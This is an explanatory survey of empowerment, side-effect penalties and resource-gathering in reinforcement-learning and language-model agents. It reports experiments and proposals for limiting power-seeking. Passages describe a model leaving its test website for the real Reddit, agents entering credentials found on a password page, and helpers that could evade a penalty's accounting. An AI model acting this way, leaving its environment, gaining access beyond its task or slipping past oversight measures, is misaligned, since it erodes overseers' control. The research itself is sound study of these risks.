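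In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in this game. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but not for sparing the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent's interference.

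The agent had one auxiliary reward function instead of many. It explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward. It then trained on its real task for about four million steps, with a penalty for changing that ability.

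| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting screen led to fewer side effects in two of the three tasks without yellow cells, but the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, again because the penalty used the starting state as its baseline.

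The penalty therefore works outside toy worlds, though nobody fully understood why. Turner and colleagues were surprised that the agent did well with one auxiliary reward and poorly with four or eight, since adding more had helped in the gridworlds. When they weighted the penalty heavily enough, the agent stopped moving.

### Later work

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna discussed a later measure of side effects, based on the agent's ability to carry out possible future tasks. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, recast the problem as a game in which a human tells an AI its real objective only after a delay. Until then, the AI does best by maximizing its expected performance over the plausible objectives. This solution does not penalize gains, so the delivery robot would take the fuel if doing so helped with some plausible objective and hindered none.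 Turner states that the thesis offers no reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models, and automatically adjust the penalty's weight to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. This version still compares actions with a cautious baseline action, but the scores can measure anything, so they don't have to count options.

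### Helpers outside the count

Critics of these penalties point out that an agent might build a helper. The penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, so if the helper's abilities don't count as the agent's own, the helper could gather resources while the agent's score stays close to the baseline. This problem matters most for designs that penalize gains, which relative reachability in its original form does not.

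One reply is that creating a capable helper would greatly change what the agent can achieve, so the penalty may deter the agent from making one. It is also unclear how freely a helper could act if it had to keep the agent's measured abilities steady. Neither reply guarantees that the penalty will remain effective. Whether it does depends on where the designer sets the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world.

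### Sustainable empowerment

Empowerment can also be brought closer to preservation without adding a baseline. Kim and Polani (2009), in *Exploring empowerment as a basis for quantifying sustainability*, count only the states from which the agent can return. In a deterministic world, $n$-step sustainable empowerment is

$$E^{\text{sust}}_n(s) = \log_2 \left|\{s' : s' \text{ is reachable from } s \text{ and } s \text{ from } s', \text{ each within } n \text{ steps}\}\right|$$

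Their example is a robot that can travel a distance $d$ on one battery charge. Ordinary empowerment counts every place within $d$ of the charging station, including those from which the robot could not get back. Sustainable empowerment counts only places within $d/2$. On an open grid with enough charge for ten steps, that reduces the count from 221 cells to 61, or from 7.79 bits to 5.93.

Kim and Polani also simulated a landscape with a ridge that an agent can step down from but can't climb back onto. Ordinary empowerment was highest both on the ridge and on the low plain. Sustainable empowerment on the ridge was more than 2 bits below its maximum, meaning the agent could return from fewer than a quarter as many places as it could where sustainable empowerment was highest. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* cites sustainable empowerment as a remedy for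 an agent that counts places it could dig down to but never climb out of.

Whether a resource adds to an agent's sustainable empowerment depends on whether the agent can replace what it uses. If the robot picks up a can of fuel that it cannot refill, no trip that burns the fuel can end with the world as it was before, so such trips add nothing to its sustainable empowerment. A larger rechargeable battery adds to it because the robot can go farther and still get back. Without a baseline that defines how much range is enough, the robot would keep preferring larger batteries as long as they brought more places within its return range and its horizon.

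## Gridworld and block-world experiments

The coins, batteries and fuel piles above are mostly thought experiments. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani gave simulated agents material to gather. The agents live among blocks of earth in a small three-dimensional world inspired by the game *Minecraft*, and choose each action by estimating their empowerment.

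### A world of earth blocks

On each turn the agent picks one of twelve actions. Four move it north, south, east or west. Six interact with the neighbouring cells, including those above and below, either picking up a block or putting one down. The last two are doing nothing and destroying the block it is carrying. It can carry only one block. The agent falls if there is nothing under it, but earth stays in place even in mid-air, so a bridge needs no supports.

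To choose an action, the agent works out which state each action would lead to. From each of those states it simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counts how many different cells they end in. It then takes the action with the highest count. The agent knows the rules of its world perfectly, so its simulations are accurate.

Twelve actions over 15 steps allow about 15 quadrillion sequences, so a sample of 1,000 is tiny, and it favours places that are easy to reach. If one random sequence in a hundred ends in a certain cell, the agent almost always counts that cell. If only one in a thousand does, the agent has a 63% chance of counting it. Only about one random sequence in 249,000 begins with a given series of five actions, so a sample of 1,000 has a 0.4% chance of including one. The method therefore gives little weight to any project that takes many exact steps, such as collecting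 blocks to build with later.

Salge, Glackin and Polani see some advantages in this estimate. Its random errors can move an agent out of a spot where every single step looks like a loss. It also favours places that the agent can reach by several routes, which makes some sense because those places are harder to cut off.

### Three bodies, three uses for earth

The first experiment takes place in a world three cells long, three wide and eight high. Earth fills the lowest five layers (45 blocks), and the 27 cells above are empty. The agent starts in the middle of the surface and acts for 1,000 turns. Salge, Glackin and Polani tried three bodies with the same controller. The climbing agent can step up onto a block one level higher, which the non-climbing agent cannot do. The flying agent can also move up and down, and does not fall.

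The flying agent usually digs downwards and destroys what it digs up. It can hover in any empty cell, so earth doesn't help it and slows it down. To descend one level through earth, the agent has to take the block below, move down and get rid of the block before it can take another. Digging from the surface to the bottom takes 14 of the 15 turns that the agent looks ahead. Once the shaft is clear, the same trip takes five turns. The agent reliably clears the central column but often leaves blocks in the corners, because removing them would add too little to justify leaving its good position in the middle.

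The climbing agent digs too, but it uses the blocks to build staircases to the upper part of the world. The pit it leaves usually also works as a staircase. In a typical run, its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which the agent mostly stayed at the top of its stairs.

The non-climbing agent usually stays where it is and leaves the earth alone. If it dug itself into a hole, it could not get out. Its estimate of its options still includes the cells it could dig down to, and it keeps those options by not digging.

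The experiment also shows how much the value of a given world depends on the agent's body. During each run, Salge, Glackin and Polani estimated how much empowerment the other two bodies would have had in the agent's place. The climbing agent's finished world gave the other two less empowerment than it gave the climber, and the flying agent's world suited neither of the others. The non-climbing agent had less empowerment than the others would have had, even in the world it had left flat.

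Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that a second agent with a similar body could climb a staircase the first agent built and gain empowerment at once, whereas an agent that has only walked to a good spot in a maze leaves nothing behind for others. Climbing the stairs does not use them up, and one agent's claim to them need not exclude another's. By the definition used here, loose blocks are a resource but a staircase is not, so an agent that builds one turns a resource into something it can use without owning.

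### A bridge made from one block

The second experiment adds lava, which flows into empty spaces and kills an agent in any neighbouring cell. A stream of lava divides a world of 5 × 6 × 5 cells, and the agent starts on the smaller side.

The agent usually takes a block of earth from one cell back from the stream, since digging at the edge would drop it next to the lava. It puts the block over the middle of the stream and crosses. In the example Salge, Glackin and Polani show, it did this within 50 turns. It never touched the lava, and it usually left in place the blocks that kept the lava from spreading.

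The agent avoids dying even though the reward has no term for death. A dead agent cannot move, so all 1,000 of its simulated sequences end in the same cell and its empowerment is zero.

The agent also does not plan to build a bridge. It looks 15 steps ahead to score a state, but it only compares states that are one action away, so each step towards the bridge has to raise the score by itself. Picking up the block seems to raise the score even before the agent uses it. One likely reason is that a randomly sampled sequence that starts with the block in hand needs one fewer specific action to end up on the far side.

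Nearly all the agents built a bridge straight away, and then their behaviour diverged. Salge, Glackin and Polani suggest this is because the bridge brings a large gain, while the later staircases and holes bring smaller ones.

In the third experiment the lava starts above the ground and spreads every fifth turn, so it will cover the surface unless something stops it. At first the agent moves to the middle and digs or places blocks without much pattern. Lava that spreads only three times in 15 turns takes away few of the cells it could reach, and the random errors in its estimates hide the difference. Once the lava is close, the agent usually does one of three things:

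- Most often, it puts a block down at the level of the lava and steps onto it. Sometimes this island is a single block, and the agent then does nothing.
- It digs a hole, covers the top with a block and excavates tunnels underneath, leaving the ceiling intact.
- It adds to blocks and holes that it has already made, mostly by accident, until they form a dam and a trench that stop the flow.

Salge, Glackin and Polani saw no agent die in about 50 runs. By the end, agents underground could reach more cells than those on islands. The researchers acknowledge that a large penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent alive, but such an agent would have had no reason to enlarge its cave.

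### What an agent with room for one block can show

These agents do acquire matter, which was one of the three questions about hoarding. The climbing agent needs several blocks for its stairs and moves them one at a time.

The agents also put blocks down or destroyed them whenever that gave them more places to go. Even an agent with room for only one block could have held on to it forever, as the robot with a stock reward did when it refused to spend its coin.

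These experiments cannot show whether an agent would acquire matter without limit. The inventory holds only one block, so the agent never has the chance to refuse a second. It could pile up earth in the world instead, but the pile would not affect its reward unless it changed where the agent could go. The first world has 72 cells, so even an agent that could reach every cell would get a reward of only 6.17 bits.

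A better test would give the agent a large inventory and a gap that takes three blocks to cross. If only position counts and there is nowhere else to build, a fourth block is useful only as a spare in case of mistakes. If the agent kept collecting blocks, its behavior would need another explanation.

The result would probably change if the agent observed different variables. Salge, Glackin and Polani suggest extending its sensors to the blocks directly around it, which could give it a reason to build many kinds of structures. Six neighbouring cells, each full or empty, have up to 64 arrangements. A flying agent that could perceive these arrangements would have a reason to keep some of the earth it now destroys.

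### Food in four rooms

The block-world agents lose nothing by having no blocks, but an agent that needs food loses all its options when it runs out of energy. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) compares several agents that have to eat to keep moving.

Their own proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards an agent for following many different paths of actions and states. The agent maximizes

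$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their importance. In most of the experiments $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so only the agent's choices count. An agent that picks each of nine actions equally often earns $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits a turn, while one that always does the same thing in a given state earns nothing.

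Unlike empowerment, which rewards an agent for having choices, this reward requires the agent to keep making varied choices, so an agent that stood still to guard a full store of energy would earn zero.

Staying alive matters because a dead agent has only one action left and can never receive reward again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that could choose freely among nine actions forever would collect about 317 bits. Walking straight to food for five turns gives up about 16 of those bits, a small loss compared with starving.

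The main test takes place in four connected rooms of five by five cells, each with food in one corner. The food never runs out. The agent's reservoir holds 100 units of energy. Every turn uses one unit, and a turn at a food source adds 10 in the standard version. No cell is more than five moves from food, so an agent with six units can always get there alive, and any energy beyond that only lets it stay away longer.

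| Agent | What earns it reward | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Path occupancy | Varied actions, now and later | Stored energy, roamed all four rooms and went straight to food when its energy was low |
| Survival | Each turn alive, plus a tiny bonus for food | Spent most of its time around one food source |
| Empowerment | The number of states it could reach in five steps | Went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food |
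| Expected free energy | Staying close to a preferred distribution of states that slightly favoured food | Settled at a food source |
| Random walker | Nothing | Starved before it had seen much of the arena |

The path-occupancy agent visited every cell during runs of 50,000 turns, except when each meal gave it little energy. When its reservoir is nearly empty, it can refill it by eating for eleven turns and then spend 99 turns elsewhere. It therefore keeps a much larger reserve than it needs to stay safe and uses it to move around the grid.

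### What the comparison says about reserves

According to the supplement by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the agent in the second row of the table mainly earns 1 for each turn that it stays alive, and its bonus for food is a hundred-thousandth as large. The row therefore doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary reward for food hoards it, although the main text describes this agent as maximizing food. Food is so plentiful in this world that many policies keep an agent alive about equally well, and the bonus favours those that stay near some of it. The agent also took a random action on 45% of its turns, a rate that the researchers chose so that it would survive about as long as the path-occupancy agent. None of the agents received a stock reward for the energy in its reservoir.

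The empowerment agent's trips to food are also hard to interpret, because the experiment does not separate two reasons for eating. The first is that energy is part of the agent's state, so eating adds reachable states in which the agent is in the same cell with a different amount of energy. The second is to avoid starvation, which cuts a five-step sequence short only when the agent has fewer than five units of energy left.

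In a further test, more informative about storage, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues varied the size of the path-occupancy agent's reservoir and recorded how often it ate. The agent had to return to the food constantly when the reservoir was small, but it could ignore food most of the time and ate less often when the reservoir was large. An agent that eats 10 units at a time still has to spend at least a tenth of its turns eating, however much it can store.

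Giving the agent an explicit reward for food produced a similar curve. The agent ate often when the food reward dominated, and its eating rate fell to a low level as the researchers gave more weight to varied action. They conclude that an agent can seem to have eating as its goal when food is only a means to keep moving.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports the same dependence on energy in a later experiment. A well-fed path-occupancy agent explored widely and switched often between food sources. With about 15 units of energy or less, it behaved much more predictably and headed for food, much as an empowerment agent would.

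### Danger, noise and a larger body

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also put a path-occupancy agent, the mouse, in a small arena with a cat. The mouse has a home that the cat cannot enter, but the only food is outside. One meal fills its reservoir, which holds 15 units in the standard version. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and ate while the food was unguarded. It went clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, whereas a survival agent in the same arena went clockwise up to 90% of the time and stayed closer to the food.

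The mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy in its reservoir, but risked getting caught to eat when it was close to starving. Stored energy therefore gave the mouse some safety as well as time to wander.

In a more realistic simulation, a four-legged robot started with 200 units of energy and could store up to 400. It used one unit per step and gained 25 by coming close to a food source. The path-occupancy robot went directly to the food, then made random excursions away from it. It generally reached the food faster than the survival robots, even after the researchers excluded one of the five trained survival robots because it often failed to find the food.

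When $\beta$ is above zero, the second entropy term rewards the agent for unpredictable results, whether or not it controls them. One version of the four rooms included a room where every action led to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a higher $\beta$ spent more time there, although far-sighted agents tended to stay away because they could not reliably get food. In another world, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time with $\beta = 0$ and nearly always with $\beta = 1$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent earned reward from the pet's random movements just as it did from its own in the noisy room.

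Empowerment would not reward this kind of randomness, but it can lead to a narrower range of behaviour. On a simulated cart with a hinged pole, the empowerment agent kept the pole close to upright, where it had the most control, while the path-occupancy agent swung it from side to side.

### A key, some bricks and a much-cited paper

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) for the idea that empowerment leads agents to acquire resources. The 2026 paper also says that simple experiments had already demonstrated resource gathering, survival and changes to the environment. The experiments in the 2015 paper support a much narrower claim.

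Mohamed and Rezende's main contribution is a way to estimate empowerment from images. Given the situation before and after a series of actions, a neural network predicts which actions the agent took. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the estimate, which is a lower bound on empowerment. In a small two-room world where Mohamed and Rezende could also compute the exact values, the correlation between the estimates and the exact values was 1.00 after rounding.

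They then studied worlds too large for the exact method, again counting options over five steps. In rooms with boxes, empowerment was high near boxes the agent could push, as in the earlier box world. In a three-dimensional simulation, an agent learned to keep away from a predator.

The experiment closest to gathering resources has two rooms, a locked door and one key. Before the agent has the key, its empowerment is highest around the key. Once it has the key, its empowerment is highest near the door. This is good evidence that an empowered agent can value an object for the places it opens up. But the key hardly counts as a resource, because it fits only one door and a second key would have been useless.

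In two other experiments, lava flows towards the agent, and the agent stops it by laying bricks. In one, the agent walls off the entrance to a corridor in a maze before the lava fills the rest of the maze. The agent uses material to protect its future movement, much as the block-world agents did a year earlier. But laying a brick is just one of its actions, and Mohamed and Rezende do not describe it searching for bricks or saving them. No agent in their experiments builds up a stock of anything.

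In all these worlds, agents gathered, rearranged or destroyed matter depending on how it affected their movement and survival. The flying agent destroyed the same earth that the climbing agent made into stairs, and the path-occupancy agent filled its reservoir and then left the food behind. But every store was finite, the largest being the walking robot's 400 units of energy, so none of these agents could have accumulated without limit even if its reward had favoured doing so.

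## Experiments in Crafter and other large environments

The block-world agents could carry only one block at a time and could do little with it except place it. Crafter, a two-dimensional game that resembles *Minecraft*, is a better test of hoarding, because a player can carry many materials and turn them into tools. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained an agent to maximize its empowerment in this game. They say no one had done this before in such a large, open-ended world.

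Danijar Hafner introduced Crafter in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). Its world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has levels of health, food, water and rest. If food, water or rest runs out, health starts to fall, and at zero the player dies. Zombies also attack, and there are more of them at night. An inventory holds whatever the player gathers or makes, and the player needs some items to get others. For example, it needs wood, stone and a nearby table to make a stone pickaxe, and needs that pickaxe to collect iron (*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, 2026).

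Researchers measure progress in Crafter by counting how many of 22 achievements a player reaches. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) lists seven for collecting something, such as wood, coal or a drink of water, six for making pickaxes and swords, four for placing something, such as a table or a plant, and five for eating, fighting and waking up. Each achievement counts once per episode, so a player gets no further credit for collecting wood after the first piece.

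### Measuring empowerment by learning skills

In Crafter, an agent chooses among 17 actions and sees 1,345 numbers at each step, so nobody can compute its empowerment exactly. Ji and colleagues estimate it with two policies that learn together, one that carries out skills and one that looks for good places to start them.

A skill here is a way of behaving that the agent selects with a random code, which in Crafter is a list of 16 numbers. The method works as follows:

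1. From some starting state, the agent draws a code at random and follows the skill policy with that code.
2. A neural network, the classifier, looks at the starting state and a later state and tries to tell which code the agent was using.
3. The skill policy earns reward when the classifier succeeds, so it learns to make different codes lead to different results.
4. The average success of the skills from a starting state gives an estimate of that state's empowerment.
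5. The second policy receives this estimate as its reward at every step, and learns to go where it is high.

Suppose there are eight equally likely codes. If the classifier always identifies the right one with certainty, the later state contains $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information about the agent's choice. If the classifier always gives the right code a probability of one half, the estimate is $\log_2(0.5/0.125) = 2$ bits. If it can do no better than a probability of one in eight, the estimate is zero, because the choice of skill has made no visible difference.

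In general, let $z$ be the code, $s_0$ the starting state, $s_+$ the later state and $q$ the probability that the classifier gives to the code. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(z \mid s_0, s_+)}{p(z)}\right] \;\le\; I(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s_0) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s_0)$$

where $\mathcal{E}(s_0)$ is the state's empowerment. The first inequality holds because an imperfect classifier misses some of the information, and the second because the agent may not have learned the best skills. The estimate is therefore a lower bound. Ji and colleagues also prove that repeated training improves the skills, but they acknowledge that the proof needs a perfect classifier and exact updates, which real training does not provide.

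Ji and colleagues draw the delay before the later state at random. In Crafter, each delay is 0.95 times as likely as the delay one step shorter. The average delay is 20 steps, about half of the delays are 14 steps or fewer, and only 0.6% are longer than 100. This distribution replaces a horizon, so the agent has little reason to prepare for anything it would do much later.

Each training episode uses both policies. The agent first looks for an empowered state and then carries out a skill from the state it reaches, so it learns skills in the places where it needs to measure them. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately from the same starting states, the agent learned some skills but collected few achievements in Crafter.

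### A hundred steps of gathering

In Crafter, the agent spent the first 100 steps of each episode seeking empowerment and up to 900 more carrying out one skill. Ji and colleagues trained the agent five times with different random seeds and tested each result in 128 new worlds. After a billion steps of training, the agents typically reached 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements in an episode, without any reward for achievements.

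Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier result for an intrinsic reward was about 5.5 achievements after the same amount of training. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) obtained that result in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* by rewarding an agent for reaching states from which its future is hard to predict. Empowerment, by contrast, rises when an agent's choices make its future more predictable. An agent can therefore make considerable progress in Crafter without any reward for control.

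The comparison also understates how much simulated experience the newer method used. For every training step that Ji and colleagues counted, they simulated about 0.9 uncounted steps to train the classifier. To produce these extra steps, they copied the state in which the agent had started its skill and tried other skills from there.

The agent's behaviour is more informative than its score. In the first phase it gathered several materials, including wood and saplings, and its estimated empowerment rose as it did so. Ji and colleagues illustrate one episode in which it collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword before the switch. From that point, different skills led it to make a pickaxe, mine stone, build a furnace, plant a sapling, sleep or defeat an enemy.

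Ji and colleagues describe this as accruing power and then spending it. They count any exercise of options as "spending", even a simulated robot walking away from the centre of a room, which uses nothing up. The agent also did not choose when to start spending, because the switch came after 100 steps regardless of what it was doing. Better evidence about spending comes from before the switch, when the policy rewarded only for having options used some of its wood on a table and a sword.

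Early in training, the agent also surrounded itself with plants and tables, which Ji and colleagues interpret as building a house for protection against enemies. This may be right, because an agent that dies loses all its options. But the agent might have placed these objects even if they gave no shelter, because its reward depended on how many different inventories it could bring about, and placing a table or a plant removes something from the inventory. Training the agent in a world without enemies would help to separate the two explanations.

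The agent also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Ji and colleagues report that a comparison agent, which received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, learned to survive but not to do more complex crafting. They give no figures for the comparison. If this difference holds up, the empowered agent made tools for some reason beyond staying alive, which may be the way its designers had defined its options.

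### Options counted over the inventory

Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment in Crafter from 12 numbers describing the inventory, one for each of the game's six materials and six tools. The agent could see everything else when choosing actions, but changes to its position, health or surroundings did not count as different outcomes.

This choice was reasonable, because if health and hunger had counted, the agent would have earned reward for controlling them precisely in both directions and might have learned to injure itself. But the choice also accounts for some of the agent's interest in materials during the experiment. An agent whose options consist of different inventories has to be able to change its inventory, and the most obvious way to do that is to gather things.

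Even so, the reward favours being able to change what one has, rather than having a lot. A full inventory that the agent could not change would give it zero bits, like the purse in the shop that it could see but never spend from. An agent with an empty inventory among trees, stones and water could reach many different inventories. A large stock helps only as far as the agent can use it within the short delays that the method counts.

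It is also unclear from the results whether the agent would keep gathering without limit. Crafter caps each item at nine, so no agent could build up a large stock. The achievement count does not measure quantities, and Ji and colleagues do not report how much the agent held over time. The first phase, in which the agent sought empowerment, lasted only 100 steps. A test of unlimited accumulation would need a game without the cap, a much longer first phase, and a record of how much of each material the agent held. It could then show whether the agent stopped collecting wood once extra wood no longer gave it new things to do.

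Most of the behavioural examples come from a single training run each. For changes to the environment, Ji and colleagues add pictures from the other four runs, but these come from selected episodes and do not show how often the behaviour occurred.

The number of achievements is also not a reliable measure of empowerment. Ji and colleagues tried a version whose reward left out a term needed to make the estimate a valid lower bound, and it reached more than 9 achievements, better than the main method. Another version, which trained the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere in an episode instead of always measuring from the state in which the skill began, also reached many achievements, even though its estimate of empowerment collapsed. In the main method, Ji and colleagues leave out the lower-bound term for the first 30% of training to encourage exploration, and then phase it in. The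 good score may therefore be largely due to exploration early in training.

These tests vary the classifier, the reward and the way the two policies share an episode, but they all define the agent's options in Crafter as different inventories. The most useful test of hoarding would define options by the agent's position alone and keep everything else the same. If the agent still gathered wood, it would have to be because wood helped it move about or stay alive.

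### An ant and a ball

Ji and colleagues did vary the observed variables in another environment, a closed arena containing a ball and a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The ant spent 100 steps seeking empowerment and 300 carrying out a skill.

In one version, empowerment depended on all 42 numbers that describe the arena, including the ant's position, the angles of its joints and the position of the ball. The ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. Its skills then took it outwards in different directions. In the other version, empowerment depended only on the ball's two coordinates. The ant went to the ball, and its skills kicked or dribbled it in different directions. During training, the ball passed through 539 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares.

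This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of variables determines what an empowered agent does. The ball was equally available in both versions, but the ant focused on it only when no other variables were counted. By the same reasoning, counting the inventory in Crafter probably had a large effect on how much the agent gathered.

But the two versions differ in other ways. When only the ball counted, it started at the centre of the arena and the ant started most of the way there, so at first walking to the ball was much the same as walking to the centre. The skills show the contrast more clearly, since they moved the ant in one version and the ball in the other.

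Counting more variables can also make the estimate less meaningful. When Ji and colleagues used all 42 numbers and always measured from the exact state in which a skill began, the classifier learned to recognize skills from tiny changes in the ant's state. The estimate rose, although the ant barely moved. Their main method for the ant compares pairs of states from throughout an episode. It also adds random noise to the classifier's input, so the agent gets no credit for differences smaller than the noise.

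A third environment had a robot gripper and three cubes on a table, and only the positions of the cubes counted. The gripper moved behind the cubes and stayed close to them, and from there its skills knocked them in different directions. It gained options by keeping the cubes within reach, without having to collect them. In Crafter, the agent's options were changes to its inventory, so they depended much more directly on collecting things.

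### Adults and children in the same game

People also gain more control as they learn to play Crafter. For *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 playing a slightly simplified version for up to 20 minutes. The players watched a short video about the controls, but nobody gave them a goal.

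Lidayan and colleagues also trained three kinds of artificial agent, with 13 runs of a million steps for each kind. The first received reward for reaching unfamiliar states and the second for visiting a wide variety of states. The third received reward for each new achievement in an episode and for regaining health, and lost reward when its health fell. Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment afterwards from records of what the players had done, and no agent in the study learned from an empowerment reward.

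The calculation covers one step ahead. For each situation a player had been in, Lidayan and colleagues used the player's own experience to estimate how many bits its next action could carry about what happened next, then added up the estimates. Actions a player had not tried counted as having random effects, so the player got little credit for options it had not discovered. A situation consisted of the thing in front of the player, the contents of the inventory and any increase in health, food, water or energy, and movement did not count.

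Adults and children with higher total empowerment tended to reach more achievements, as did those who visited a wider variety of situations. The average amount of new information per episode was not associated with more achievements. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may be a good guide early in exploration and control a better one later.

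The total rises steadily partly because it is a sum over every situation, so it tends to grow as a player has more experiences. A situation includes the contents of the inventory, so holding four pieces of wood counts as a different situation from holding three. A player who gathered wood for no purpose and tried a few actions after each piece would therefore also raise the total. This means the measure cannot distinguish learning to use tools from piling up materials.

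A correlation also does not show that the players wanted more options. Skilful players might reach more achievements for some other reason and gain control along the way. This happened with the artificial agent that was rewarded for achievements and health, which ended up with about as much empowerment as the novelty-seeking agent and more than the children. It received no reward for options, but tools and materials helped it earn the rewards it did receive.

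### Passwords and web pages

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies language models that act by writing text, for example to click a link or fill in a form. Here too, the agents receive no reward for empowerment. Song and colleagues only measure it, using effective empowerment, the control that an agent actually exercises.

Song and colleagues train neural networks to predict later observations, once from the current observation alone and once from the current observation and the agent's action. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to predict, the action had a large influence. The networks convert text into lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation can count as the same. In small worlds where the researchers could also calculate this influence directly, the rank correlation between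 the networks' estimates and the calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94.

One of these worlds was a five-by-five grid with boxes. The agent had very little empowerment when fixed boxes confined it to two cells, more when it had a way out, and most when it could push the boxes. As in the earlier box world, boxes that the agent could move increased its control.

In tests on realistic websites, agents with more empowerment usually did better at their assigned tasks, but there were exceptions. The model Qwen2.5-32B left the test copy of the forum site Reddit in 43 of 106 runs and went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. This gave it many pages to choose from and a high empowerment score, but it did badly at its tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. They scored higher on empowerment than a larger model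 because their commands determined which error came back. In both cases, as with the board of idle toggles, the agents had plenty of control over things that did not matter.

Song and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent gains access to something. They changed an online shop's administration site so that agents started logged out. To do its task, an agent had to find a page of usernames and passwords and enter the right ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, but in none of the 20 runs without that memory. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 runs. Current models are much stronger, so these success rates don't show what agents can do now.

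Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative estimate to approximation error. The difference between valid and invalid details came mainly from passwords. For usernames, the difference was too uncertain to count as a finding, perhaps because a correct username does not give access without the right password.

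Song and colleagues present this as a case study in power-seeking, because an agent that logs in can control much more of the site. They add that high empowerment does not by itself mean an agent is seeking power. Here the agent needed to log in to do what its users had asked. Song and colleagues describe the password page as hidden, but the standard instructions in their appendix include its address.

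The experiment is more useful as an example of an agent gaining options without gaining resources. A password, like other knowledge, does not count as a resource here. After logging in, the agent could change products and orders throughout the shop, but it held no more money, goods or computing power than before. Someone who monitored only the agent's accumulated resources would therefore have missed the moment when its options increased most.

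## Keeping resources without spending them

In Crafter, the agent went from building up options to using them because the researchers switched its policy after 100 steps. An agent rewarded only for having options might never start using them by itself.

Suppose a train ticket can be used once, to travel from any of nine cities to any other in one day. An agent has one ticket, cannot get another and observes only which city it is in. It could be in any of the nine cities tomorrow, so its one-day empowerment is $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. If it travels, it can never leave the city where it arrives, so its empowerment is zero from then on. If its reward each day is its empowerment, it will never use the ticket, even though the ticket raises its empowerment only by making travel possible.

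Patience makes no difference to this choice. Travelling lowers every later reward, so the agent stays where it is at any discount factor.

However, it protects only a limited stock. One ticket already gives the agent access to every city, so a second would add nothing. An agent with two tickets is therefore indifferent to using one of them, but keeps the last one forever. For the same reason, the agent in the five-step shop would keep its last five coins.

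The agent will still invest a resource to gain more options. It would exchange its ticket for a car that reaches twelve cities, because its empowerment would rise to 3.58 bits. This is consistent with the experiments in which agents made stairs from blocks or a table from wood, since the stairs and the table could open up further options. But the agent has no reason to consume a resource, meaning to use it up for a result that leads to nothing else.

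### An AI that maximizes a person's options

This reluctance matters more when the options belong to somebody else. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes building AI that maximizes the empowerment of humans instead of its own. Whatever people want in the distant future, he argues, they will first need things like knowledge, health, wealth and influence. An AI could therefore help them without a detailed model of their values. In the discussion below the essay, he puts the idea as a limit:

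$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t P(w_t)\right) \approx f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t V(w_t)\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ is the person's unknown values, $P$ is a measure of the person's power, $\beta$ is the discount factor and $f$ turns a score into the best plan for achieving it. For a patient enough person, the best plan for gaining power should be nearly the same as the best plan for achieving what they value. Cannell adds that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change over time, so an AI that made a mistaken version of them permanent could do lasting harm.

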